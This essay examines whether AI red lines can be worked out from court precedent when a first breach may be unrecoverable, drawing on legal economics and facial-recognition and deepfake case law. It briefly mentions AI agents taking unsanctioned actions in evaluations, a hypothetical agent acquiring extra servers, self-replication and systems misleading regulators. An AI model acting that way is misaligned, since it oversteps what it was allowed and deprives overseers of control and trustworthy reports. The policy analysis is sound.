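# Can AI red lines be learned from precedent when the first breach may be unrecoverable?

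## What is the problem with waiting for the first case?

An AI red line is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may do with them, that its supporters want to hold in every case, whatever the costs and benefits. One example is a ban on social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct and treats them better or worse for it. Another is a rule that no AI system may copy itself without human permission.

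Legislators can define what each AI red line covers in advance, or courts and regulators can work it out as breaches come before them. Much of ordinary law developed through the courts in this way. But courts can learn from a breach only if they survive it, and for a few of the proposed red lines, some people doubt that they would.

### Uses and behaviours

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight co-authors sort red lines into use bans, which restrict people, and behaviour limits, which restrict the AI system itself, whatever its user has asked for. The EU's AI Act, for instance, limits how anyone may use AI-based video surveillance. Under a behaviour limit, an AI agent must not spy through webcams even where spying would help with a legitimate request. Their examples of behaviour limits include bans on unauthorised self-replication,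 breaking into computer systems and advising on weapons of mass destruction.

Use bans and limits on system behaviour also tend to be enforced at different times. Russell and his co-authors expect use bans to work like most constraints on human conduct, with penalties after a breach. Limits on system behaviour might combine design requirements in advance with penalties afterwards, depending on how severe the harm is and whether it can feasibly be prevented. Existing law relies far more on use bans. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier AI developer, including the EU. It found prohibitions on how people use a system nearly four times as often as prohibitions on what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". This is a working paper and its dataset is still changing, but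 moderate revisions would not eliminate so large a difference.

On the behaviour side there is a short list from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines:

- No AI system should have the ability to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and take part.
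- None should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four.

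Three of these forbid an ability rather than an act, so a system that could copy itself would be over the line even if it never did. Several also contain a word that somebody will have to interpret, such as "unduly" for a system increasing its power or "substantially" for helping a weapons designer.

### The Global Call and its deadline

Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025. By mid-2026 they listed more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 Nobel and Turing laureates, and over 90 organisations. The signatories asked governments to have an international agreement on red lines already operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers deliberately endorsed no particular list, but their examples include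 mass surveillance, AI control of nuclear launches, self-replication and systems that nobody can shut down. They also described more modest outcomes for 2026, such as a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that opens talks on a treaty.

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", initiated by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. They called for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to explore an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the text is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The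 next day Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, a phrase that appears in the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

November brought two more appeals. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) pointed out that the text sets no shared risk limits, and reported a complaint from CeSIA, an organiser of the red-lines campaign, that the text lacks teeth. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states at a summit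 in Barbados on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. That puts the target in late 2027. The Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described the summit's closing declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

The end-of-2026 deadline will very probably pass without agreed prohibitions. The autumn texts deal mostly with testing, incident reporting and oversight, which would help governments notice a breach but do little to define one. If nobody defines the red lines beforehand, the first incident will largely determine what they are.

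At the launch, CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, said the organisers' goal was "to prevent large-scale, potentially irreversible risks before they happen", not to react after a major incident (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). The historian Yuval Noah Harari, a signatory, gave a different reason for not waiting: with AI, "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". Preventing harm is a reason for nearly every prohibition, including the one on murder, and courts have still learned a great deal about what the law of murder covers by trying murder cases. Harari's concern is that after a serious AI breach, that kind of learning might not be possible.

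### Writing it out, or working it out

Codification means writing out the content of a prohibition before the conduct occurs. A precedent is a decided case that later decision-makers must either follow or explain departing from. The legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished the related legal terms "rule" and "standard" by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before people act, while whoever judges the act sets a standard's content afterwards.

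A residents' committee in a block of flats could set a rule, such as no music after ten at night, or it could ban "unreasonable noise" and deal with complaints as they come in. Under the second approach, it might allow someone an hour of drum practice at six in the evening and tell someone else to stop drilling at seven on a Sunday. After a dozen complaints, everyone in the building knows roughly what the phrase means, and nobody had to foresee the drums. The early complainants lost some sleep, but that is tolerable in exchange for a ban that fits the building.

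Now suppose the committee bans "unsafe gas fittings" and plans to learn what counts as unsafe in the same way. The first clear example could destroy the building and kill the committee.

Fixing AI red lines in advance runs into the same difficulty that makes a standard like "unreasonable noise" attractive, which is that it is hard to specify beforehand exactly what counts. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the IDAIS line on power-seeking as the hard example. It is unclear whether that line covers a persuasive answer to a question, or an AI system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task. The post offers a tighter wording, an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but "substantially" still has to be interpreted. Self-replication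 is easier to define because copying is an identifiable act. For the general problem, the post recommends marking what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area between them through analysis and specific case studies. This is very close to using precedent, and it leaves open where the case studies come from.

### The argument in four steps

Here, a clear breach means an event that nearly everyone would agree crosses the red line. Harm is irreparable when nothing can undo it for its victims, though courts and governments still function. An unrecoverable breach is one after which no institution can judge it, revise the rule or enforce it. A survivable breach is a clear breach after which institutions can still do those things and learn from it.

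A breach is unrecoverable if it leaves no one able to judge it and apply the lesson. Harm can be irreparable without having that effect, and the number of victims matters only so far as it affects people's ability to judge the breach. If someone used an AI system to design a poison and killed a thousand people with it, the harm would be irreparable, but investigators would still collect the evidence, a court would decide whether the developer had crossed the line, and the ruling would set a precedent for other developers. Loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain, could fall into either category. Where control is extremely costly but possible to regain, someone may still be able to hold an inquiry. The word "irreversible", which campaigners use freely, causes confusion because it covers both irreparable harm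 and unrecoverable breaches.

With those terms the argument goes:

1. A prohibition that gets its content from precedent needs decided cases.
2. Decided cases come from breaches that institutions survive.
3. For some red lines, the first clear breach may be unrecoverable.
4. So nobody can count on learning the content of those red lines from breaches.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1, which follows from what a precedent is. Step 3 has little force for use bans such as the one on social scoring. A system that wrongly denies someone a job or a benefit may cause that person irreparable harm, but the courts will still be able to rule on the case.

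Most objections are to step 2. A judge needs facts and the authority to decide, but it isn't obvious that the facts have to include a full breach. People have proposed four substitutes, each with a counterpart in the block of flats. A near miss is an event that could have become a clear breach or a disaster but did not, through luck or a safeguard, as when a neighbour smells gas in time. In Barbados, Guterres said that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. A hypothetical is an invented set of facts for testing where a prohibition begins and ends, as when the committee asks itself about a camping stove on a balcony. In a staged case, testers deliberately give an AI system the chance to cross a line where it can do no real harm, much as an inspector might pressure-test the pipes with air. A precursor is an earlier, smaller act or condition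 on the path to a disaster, such as letting an uncertified fitter start work, and people can measure it or prohibit it for its own sake. If any of these can take the place of a real breach, step 2 is false as it stands and the conclusion is much weaker.

People disagree about step 3 because they expect different things to happen. Someone who thinks AI systems will fail in small ways long before they fail in large ones can say that many clear, survivable breaches will come first. This is partly right, because several IDAIS lines are low enough that the first breach could be minor. One covers cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, which a bank could survive, and a ban on the mere ability to self-replicate could catch a system in a sealed laboratory. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten evaluation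 runs, one of several such disclosures in 2026, and people were able to examine them afterward. The reply is that a run of small breaches is weak evidence about the first large one, particularly if the systems change in between.

The word "may" in step 3 also matters, because the argument holds even if the first clear breach will probably be recoverable. The chance of an unrecoverable one only has to be too large to accept, since one such breach ends the learning for good. Someone can accept step 3 and still prefer to wait if they think the chance is tiny and expect a premature ban to be badly drawn and expensive. No definition will settle that disagreement, because it is about probabilities and how much harm bad rules would do.

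Step 4 concerns only what a prohibition means. People often confuse it with two other complaints about acting only after a breach, one about deterrence and the other about political will. The OECD post argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to irreversible loss of human control. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House analysis according to which meaningful global coordination becomes feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. On that view, the first disaster is useful mainly because it frightens governments into agreeing, whatever it teaches them about definitions. This, too, works only if governments survive the disaster.

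Step 4 also does not show that codification will work. IDAIS wants researchers to make the red lines testable before there is a meaningful risk of any system crossing them, and it wants developers to carry the burden of proof. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, many developers of current language models probably could not meet that burden. They also could not begin until they knew precisely what to prove, and for lines like the one on power-seeking, cases were supposed to provide that precision.

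## How does a line get drawn case by case, and what does that require?

Common law is the law that judges build up through their decisions. In 1870 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote that its merit is that it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards" (quoted in Sherwin 2006). Rachlinski (2006) describes judges as making law from the ground up, one dispute at a time, and legislatures as making it from the top down.

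Suppose a statute forbids AI agents to "unduly increase their own power", which is close to the IDAIS wording. A shipping company asks an agent to reorganise its records. The job runs slowly, so the agent rents forty extra servers on the company's account, finishes, and releases the servers. A regulator fines the developer, and the developer appeals. The tribunal first establishes what the agent did, what the company had authorised, and what the agent kept. Then it rules and gives its reasons. Suppose it allows the conduct because the agent stayed within the company's budget and released the servers afterwards.

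The reasons matter more than the result, because later tribunals use them to decide which new cases resemble this one. A year later another agent also stays within budget, but it leaves its servers running for later use. The developer asks the tribunal to follow the first ruling. The regulator asks it to distinguish that ruling, which means accepting it as correct but holding that different facts call for a different result. If the regulator wins, every developer knows that the line falls between releasing the servers and keeping them, even though nobody has had to define "unduly".

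### How fast the uncertainty shrinks

All acts of this kind could be placed on a scale from 0, where an agent opens a second browser window, to 100, where it takes over a country's data centres. The true line is the point careful judges would settle on if they could consider every possible case. In this example the line is at 37, though nobody knows that.

The first dispute concerns an act at 50. The tribunal forbids it, so the line must lie between 0 and 50. The tribunal then allows an act at 25, forbids one at 37.5, and allows two more, at 31.25 and about 34.4. After these five rulings, the line must lie between 34.4 and 37.5, a zone about 3 points wide. Each ruling on a case at the midpoint halves the uncertain zone, so *n* rulings leave a zone 100/2ⁿ points wide.

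Real disputes do not turn up at the midpoint, so suppose that the cases and the line fall at random places on the scale. Five cases and the line then cut the scale into seven pieces averaging about 14 points each. The uncertain zone is the two pieces next to the line, so it averages about 29 points wide. Narrowing that average to 3 points would take more than sixty cases.

It's worse if the cases cluster far from the line. Five disputes at 88, 90, 92, 95 and 97 all end in the same ruling and leave everything from 0 to 88 unsettled. Serious accidents tend to cluster like this, because an act that causes a disaster is usually well over any line people would have drawn. A clear breach may show that a danger is real, or which facts a definition has to include, but people learn little from it about where the line is. They learn most of that from disputed cases close to the line.

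This counts against a simple version of the argument about unrecoverable breaches. If the borderline cases are the informative ones, losing the chance to study a catastrophe may not reduce precision much. But the halving procedure needs cases from both sides of the line. In the example, the acts at 50 and 37.5 were breaches. If every act past the line were unrecoverable, tribunals could rule only on acts below it. They might allow acts at 10, 20 and 30, each time raising the lower limit of the uncertain zone, but the upper limit would stay at 100, because only a breach could lower it and no one would be left to rule on that breach. Lawmakers could avoid this by drawing the legal line well short of the point where disaster begins, but then they would need another way to estimate that point.

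The example also assumes that tribunals never make mistakes. Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer dropped that assumption in *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), which models appeal judges who have policy preferences and can, with some effort, distinguish earlier rulings. Such judges distort the law, but Gennaioli and Shleifer found that it still improves on average, because different judges' biases tend to cancel out and each distinction makes the law more precise. A line that gets only one ruling keeps that judge's bias, because there are no later rulings to offset it.

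### Kaplow's three stages

Whether it is worth waiting for cases depends on what waiting costs. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) sets out the usual economic analysis, which divides the life of a law into three stages. At promulgation, lawmakers either pay to work out the law's content, which produces a rule, or leave it vague, which produces a standard. At the action stage, people decide whether to find out what the law requires, perhaps by paying a lawyer, and then act. At adjudication, someone applies the law to what they did, after first working out its content if it is a standard. Rules cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also less likely to behave as a standard turns out to require, because its content is harder to predict.

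In Kaplow's example, lawmakers could study chemicals and publish a list of the hazardous ones, or they could ban the careless disposal of "hazardous substances" and let courts decide what that covers. Suppose studying one chemical costs $2 million and arguing about it in court costs $200,000 each time. For an obscure compound likely to produce three cases, leaving the question to the courts costs $600,000 and is the better choice. For a common solvent likely to produce a hundred cases, it costs $20 million, and lawmakers should do the study. This is why Kaplow found that a standard, like the general ban, suits conduct that occurs rarely.

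Once a court has ruled that the solvent is hazardous, later courts don't have to hear all the evidence again, and workshops can treat the ruling as a rule. With precedent, the total cost might be little more than $200,000, far less than the study. But thousands of workshops may pour the solvent away for years without any guidance before anyone brings the first case. With the obscure compound, the wait could be decades. Standards are therefore cheapest for rare conduct, where precedents form most slowly. Kaplow's result is a reason not to spend money drafting rules for such conduct, but it doesn't show that cases will ever make the standard clear.

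Kaplow's framework favours standards for rare events when the stakes are moderate. Loss of control and AI-enabled mass killing are also rare, but their stakes are enormous, so the framework favours a rule for them as long as it changes behaviour even slightly. Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* sets out the simplest version of the model, in which nobody looks up the law before acting. Lawmakers compare the one-time cost of writing a rule with the cost of each enforcement proceeding multiplied by the expected number of accidents. The size of the harm matters only indirectly, through the care people take. In the fuller version, some people look up the law and take better precautions when the rule is clear, so lawmakers count that benefit too. If a clear rule cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, it would be worth $5 billion a year, which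 is more than any rule costs to draft.

This model does not account for unrecoverable breaches, and it gives an absurd answer for them. It assumes an adjudicator at stage three, as any model of ordinary law would. If a breach leaves no court standing, the standard becomes cheaper in the model because there is no trial to pay for, even though the threat of a penalty and the ruling that would have guided everyone else are also gone. Many international agreements lack a stage three even without such a breach, because the states that sign them usually interpret them for themselves. A global red line written as a standard with no tribunal would accumulate competing interpretations instead of the precedents that a domestic law would accumulate.

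Posner doubts that lawmakers can make calculations like these. They would need to know the cost of writing a rule, the chance of an accident with and without it, the harm an accident would do, and the price of legal advice. If they could learn all that from hearings and studies, Posner argues, they would also learn what the rule should be and could simply enact it. In the red-lines debate, this objection applies both to people who prefer to wait because the risk is tiny and to people who want rules now because it is large, since both rely on estimates that would take them much of the way to a definition.

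Stage three can also come before any harm, as when police charge a driver with dangerous driving even though nobody was hurt. An AI regulator could likewise enforce a standard by judging a company's precautions.

### Learning from what firms do

*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator who learns this way. Its example is bank capital, the shareholders' money that keeps a bank solvent when it makes losses. More capital makes the financial system safer, but only the bank itself knows what holding more would cost it. Under a rule, the regulator sets the requirement from what it already believes about those costs. Under a standard, it tells banks to take due care, watches how much capital they choose to hold, and then sets one requirement for all of them. Banks that guessed too low must then add capital and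 pay an adjustment cost for doing so late.

In one numerical example, high capital at a bank is worth 0.5 to everyone else. It costs a low-cost bank 0.1 and a high-cost bank 1, and changing course later costs 0.05. The regulator doesn't know what share of banks are low-cost, so it treats every share as equally likely. A bank's average cost is then 0.55, which is more than the benefit, so the best possible rule is to require nothing, for a gain of zero. Under a standard, the low-cost banks raise capital straight away and the others wait. The regulator then requires high capital from every bank if more than about 55 per cent have raised it, and the average gain is 0.076 per bank. If the regulator starts with a better idea of the share, so that extreme values are less likely, the gain falls to 0.046, because waiting is worth more when the regulator knows less at the start.

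This method works without any bank failing, which is a serious objection to the idea that a standard gets its content only from breaches. But Kotowski and colleagues also show that it breaks down if changing course later costs more than the precaution itself costs a low-cost bank. All the banks then make the same opening choice, and the regulator learns nothing. When adjustment is expensive, a single large bank can go beyond hiding its costs and deliberately choose low capital, knowing that the regulator will not then think it worth forcing a change. They conclude that the regulator would do better in that situation to commit to a rule first, because a bank cannot influence a rule that is already set. They add that a regulator can often learn something useful even from firms that are trying to influence it.

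Applying this to AI is an inference, since they wrote about banks and pollution. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so each is large relative to the market. If one of them released an agent that can copy itself between servers, and thousands of customers came to rely on it, a regulator interpreting a vague ban on self-replication would be under pressure to decide that the ban allows this kind of copying. The amount of pressure depends on how hard it is to remove the ability. If a small software change is enough, the company can adjust easily and a vague standard looks better. If the company would have to train a new model, the case for settling the matter beforehand is much stronger.

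In their model, Kotowski and colleagues also assume that the regulator knows the benefit of extra care and is unsure only of its cost. With AI red lines, the larger uncertainty is about the danger, and regulators most need to learn which acts lead towards disaster and how likely they are to end there. A company's caution might reveal some of what it privately believes about the danger, but it would also reflect the company's appetite for risk and its hurry to beat a competitor, and an outsider would struggle to separate these influences.

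Kotowski and colleagues also explain in a footnote why suing firms afterwards is a poor alternative when one firm's risky conduct endangers a whole industry or economy. After a massive harm, the firm would be "judgment proof", meaning it could not pay the damages. A court could still set a precedent, but a company that expects to be bankrupt has less reason to worry about the ruling.

### How much one case can change

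On the 0 to 100 scale, each ruling is one more piece of information, but people sometimes learn far more than that from a single case. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Learning What is Similar*, begin with the election of Barack Obama. Among presidents since the Second World War, his election changed the record from no African-Americans out of eleven to one out of twelve. This small change in frequency greatly changed what people thought possible. Argenziano and Gilboa's explanation is that people learn from the past how often something happens in similar cases, and also learn which cases count as similar, which they call second-order induction. After 2008, a candidate's race looked like a worse guide to who could win.

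A precedent can also make a feature matter more. Revolts against Soviet control failed in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Poland broke away in 1989, after the Soviet Union had adopted *glasnost*, its policy of openness. The success rate is one in three if all three attempts are equally relevant, but one in one if *glasnost* changed the situation and only Poland's attempt is relevant.

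To determine which reading people will adopt, Argenziano and Gilboa propose predicting each case from the others and seeing which way of grouping the cases gives smaller errors. When *glasnost* is ignored, the predictions for Hungary and Czechoslovakia each average one failure and one success, giving 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25. The prediction for Poland, from two failures, is 0, with an error of 1, so the total is 1.5. When *glasnost* counts, Hungary and Czechoslovakia are each predicted perfectly from the other. Poland has no similar case, so its prediction is an even 0.5, and the total error is 0.25. On this test, one case is enough to make people treat the older cases as belonging to a different era.

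If Poland is removed, both remaining attempts came before *glasnost*, so grouping the cases by it makes no difference to the errors, and the record contains no evidence about whether it matters. Argenziano and Gilboa note that one may by convention drop a feature that never varies. This suggests a problem for AI. If every decided case so far concerns agents that people could switch off, those cases contain no evidence about whether the rulings would carry over to an agent that nobody could switch off, and a tribunal that follows its records will tend to assume that they do. The first case involving such an agent would correct the mistake only if people survived to hear it.

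Argenziano and Gilboa say the model also explains why a reputation is easier to establish at the outset than to regain. A regulator who ignores the first few breaches of a red line may therefore need more than one firm ruling later to convince companies that the line will be enforced.

### Schauer's objection

If one case can change so much, it matters whether it is a good one to learn from. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, challenges the traditional view that a live dispute helps a judge make law by presenting real people and real facts. A legal rule covers many people and situations, but the judge is looking at only one. Schauer argues that the need to decide that dispute can lead a court to think its striking features are more typical than they are, so that the case misleads the court more than it informs it. Holmes had complained in 1904 that great cases make bad law, but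 he thought of them as exceptions, whereas Schauer's doubts extend to ordinary cases and perhaps to the common-law method in general.

In *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply to Schauer, Sherwin finds his account of these risks very persuasive but suggests that his overall verdict on the common law may be too severe. Legislators react to striking cases too. Rachlinski cites a statute about a single patient, Theresa Schiavo, whose feeding had become the subject of a court battle. Congress declared in the statute that the law set no precedent for future legislation.

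For ordinary prohibitions, more cases partly solve this problem. A court that has seen forty disputes about facial recognition can tell which features of the first one were peculiar to it. But with a very rare kind of breach, the first case may be the only one for decades. If the first AI-assisted mass poisoning involved a public chatbot, lawmakers might write their definition around chatbots and miss the automated laboratory that poses the larger danger. Schauer's objection therefore weakens the argument for waiting even when the first breach is survivable. It also means that people lose less by never having a case to learn from, since its lesson might have misled them.

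### What precedent needs

A prohibition can get its content from cases if five conditions hold.

Drawing a line case by case requires similar cases to recur. Posner observes that courts tend to derive a rule when earlier decisions have reached similar results on recurring facts. When those decisions are sparse or inconsistent, a court may fall back on a standard, which in effect leaves future courts to determine the rule.

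Drawing a line case by case requires the cases to be comparable, so that a ruling on one bears on the next. This is harder with AI than with noise or solvents, because AI systems change so quickly. A ruling about an agent that could work unattended for ten minutes may be a poor guide to one that can work for a week.

The cases have to be visible to someone outside the company. The IDAIS line against systems that mislead their designers or regulators meets this requirement least well, because regulators won't notice a successful breach. The cases that come to light will be the clumsy ones, and a line drawn from them may miss competent deception.

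Drawing a line case by case requires cases that are attributable, meaning that investigators can establish what the system did and who answers for it. For the line on weapons of mass destruction, they would have to show that an AI system "substantially" increased someone's ability to design a weapon, which means working out what that person could have done without it. If several agents from different developers contributed, their combined help may have crossed the line even though no single developer did.

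The cases also have to be survivable. Governments can help meet the other conditions, for example by requiring companies to report incidents and keep logs, or to describe cases in a common format so that tribunals can compare them. These measures would make learning faster and more reliable, but none would help after an unrecoverable breach, because no tribunal would be left to learn from it.

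## Why do cases accumulate for human-rights bans on AI uses?

Courts have now ruled several times on police use of facial recognition, which makes it a good example of how case law on AI forms. Live facial recognition software measures the faces that pass a camera and compares them with a watchlist, a set of images the police choose beforehand. People who object to it rely mostly on the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life and allows a government to interfere with it only under a sufficiently clear law and only as far as necessary.

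### Facial recognition in court

South Wales Police tested live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was on none of the watchlists, was near the cameras twice and sued. In *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal unanimously found the trial unlawful, partly because the force had no clear guidance on where officers could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist. On the first day Bridges complained of, one watchlist held 536 people, in effect everyone in the area whom the police suspected of a crime. The judges also criticised the force for not checking whether the software was biased by race or sex, although they saw no clear evidence that it was.

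The Court of Appeal rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. It found that the benefits were potentially great and the effect on him was minor. Police could therefore keep using facial recognition if they wrote better rules for it. According to the court, all sides had cooperated to get legal guidance while the system was still on trial and before police rolled it out nationally.

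Nikolay Glukhin staged a one-man protest on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist holding a banner. Police used facial recognition to identify him and arrested him on a metro train, and he was later convicted of failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, call this the court's first judgment on facial recognition.

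Bridges won because the police rules were vague, which left open whether clearer rules would have made the practice lawful. In Glukhin's case, the European Court of Human Rights also asked whether the police needed to use facial recognition at all. It found no "pressing social need" for using such an intrusive tool against a peaceful protester, and stressed that his only offence was failing to give notice of his protest. Clearer rules would therefore not have made the practice lawful in his case.

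Clearview AI, an American company, raised a different problem because it runs no police cameras. Its software collects photographs of faces from the public internet into a database, which clients search by uploading a picture. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it already held.

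Clearview appealed, arguing that UK law did not apply to it. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal agreed and cancelled the fine because Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies and their contractors, as DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains. Two years later the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that working for foreign police does not exempt a private company. It also held that collecting and sorting people's data by machine for possible later use can count as monitoring their behaviour, even if no human is watching, and that the law covers a company whose data processing is related to someone else's monitoring.

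The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the fine, but Clearview first asked the Court of Appeal to decide whether the law reaches it. The court heard the appeal over three days in October 2026, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December. After more than four years, UK judges have not decided whether Clearview's conduct was lawful. The company now says that the deletion order would put it out of business, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Kotowski and colleagues modelled this kind of costly late adjustment with banks.

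The most recent ruling also concerned police cameras. In February 2024 Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with young people affected by violence, was walking near London Bridge when the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy, arguing that it gave officers too much choice about where to use the cameras and whom to look for.

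The claimants lost in the High Court of Justice's *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The judges compared the policy with the one in Bridges's case and found that the Metropolitan Police had filled the gaps. The policy allows three uses: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be in a particular place. It also lists who may go on a watchlist. To find crime hotspots, the force divides London into small hexagons and picks those whose crime figures over three years are in the top quarter for the local command area. Officers may also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants thought too vague. The judges took it to mean the force's collective, evidence-based experience, not one officer's hunch.

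A police force can now compare its own policy on live facial recognition with one that failed in court and one that passed. It still doesn't know whether its use of the technology is necessary, because the claimants didn't argue that point. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, adds that discrimination was barely argued either, and that the judges declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the question speculation. Two months later the Met announced that it would put cameras on lampposts and other street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The Met says officers will be able to move these cameras, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026), so even this rollout may not settle what happens with permanent ones. Thompson intends to appeal, and the government said in May that it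 would write rules for police facial recognition into legislation.

### What the Dutch court did about a secret formula

Judges were also developing limits on scoring people. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. It combined records from different public bodies to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8.

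The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the government would not disclose how the system calculated risk, so neither the court nor the people it flagged could check whether it was accurate or discriminatory. The court did not need to establish that SyRI had wrongly accused any particular person, because the missing safeguards were enough. The government did not appeal. Bridges also won without showing that he had suffered much. In human-rights cases, courts can often rule on how a government uses a system before they know how much damage it has done.

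### From decisions to a written ban

The EU has since turned some of these limits into rules. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans social scoring and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV footage. Several regulators had already penalised Clearview for collecting faces in this way by the time the Act was adopted in 2024, so lawmakers were banning a practice they had seen.

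Article 5 also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life. Courts will have to decide what those words cover, so writing the ban into law has settled only part of where the line falls.

Lawmakers added another prohibition in 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the spread of "nudification" tools, which digitally undress a person in a photograph, to 2017 and reports that pornographic deepfake apps have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sued over fake images of herself in 2024. Yet when the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, it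 mainly aimed to simplify the Act and delay some of its obligations.

Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would produce sexualised pictures of real people. One showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. According to Entrevue, Grok helped produce millions of sexually explicit images, some of them of minors. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and the European Commission opened formal investigations.

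The amendments to the AI Act were still under negotiation, so politicians could add a ban to them. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) had requested by 26 February, Ireland supported adding one to Article 5 but asked for careful drafting. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. It would probably have taken much longer without a suitable bill already under negotiation.

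UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, says that lawmakers introduced the ban after the international outrage over Grok, and the timing supports that. The scandal mainly supplied political will, since people had been making these images for about eight years and there was little doubt that doing so was wrong.

The Grok case may also have taught lawmakers something about where to draw the line. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, so a ban limited to apps designed for undressing people would have missed it. The adopted ban also covers providers that do too little to prevent this use of their systems. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers need "adequate technical safeguards", which may include safe prompt design or abuse detection. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January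 2027, after which regulators and courts will have to judge whether actual products meet that standard. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The timing of those cases is uncertain. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible, according to figures from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation reported by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national regulators that are supposed to help enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

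### Why these bans meet the conditions

Facial recognition easily meets the first of the five conditions for precedent, that similar cases recur. One Welsh force used it 50 times in two years, and London's police have made more than 2,000 arrests with it since the start of 2024. The cases are also easy to compare. The cameras and software have improved since 2017, but the police still choose a list of people and a place to look for them, so judges in 2026 could ask the Metropolitan Police the same questions about "who" and "where" that earlier judges had asked South Wales Police.

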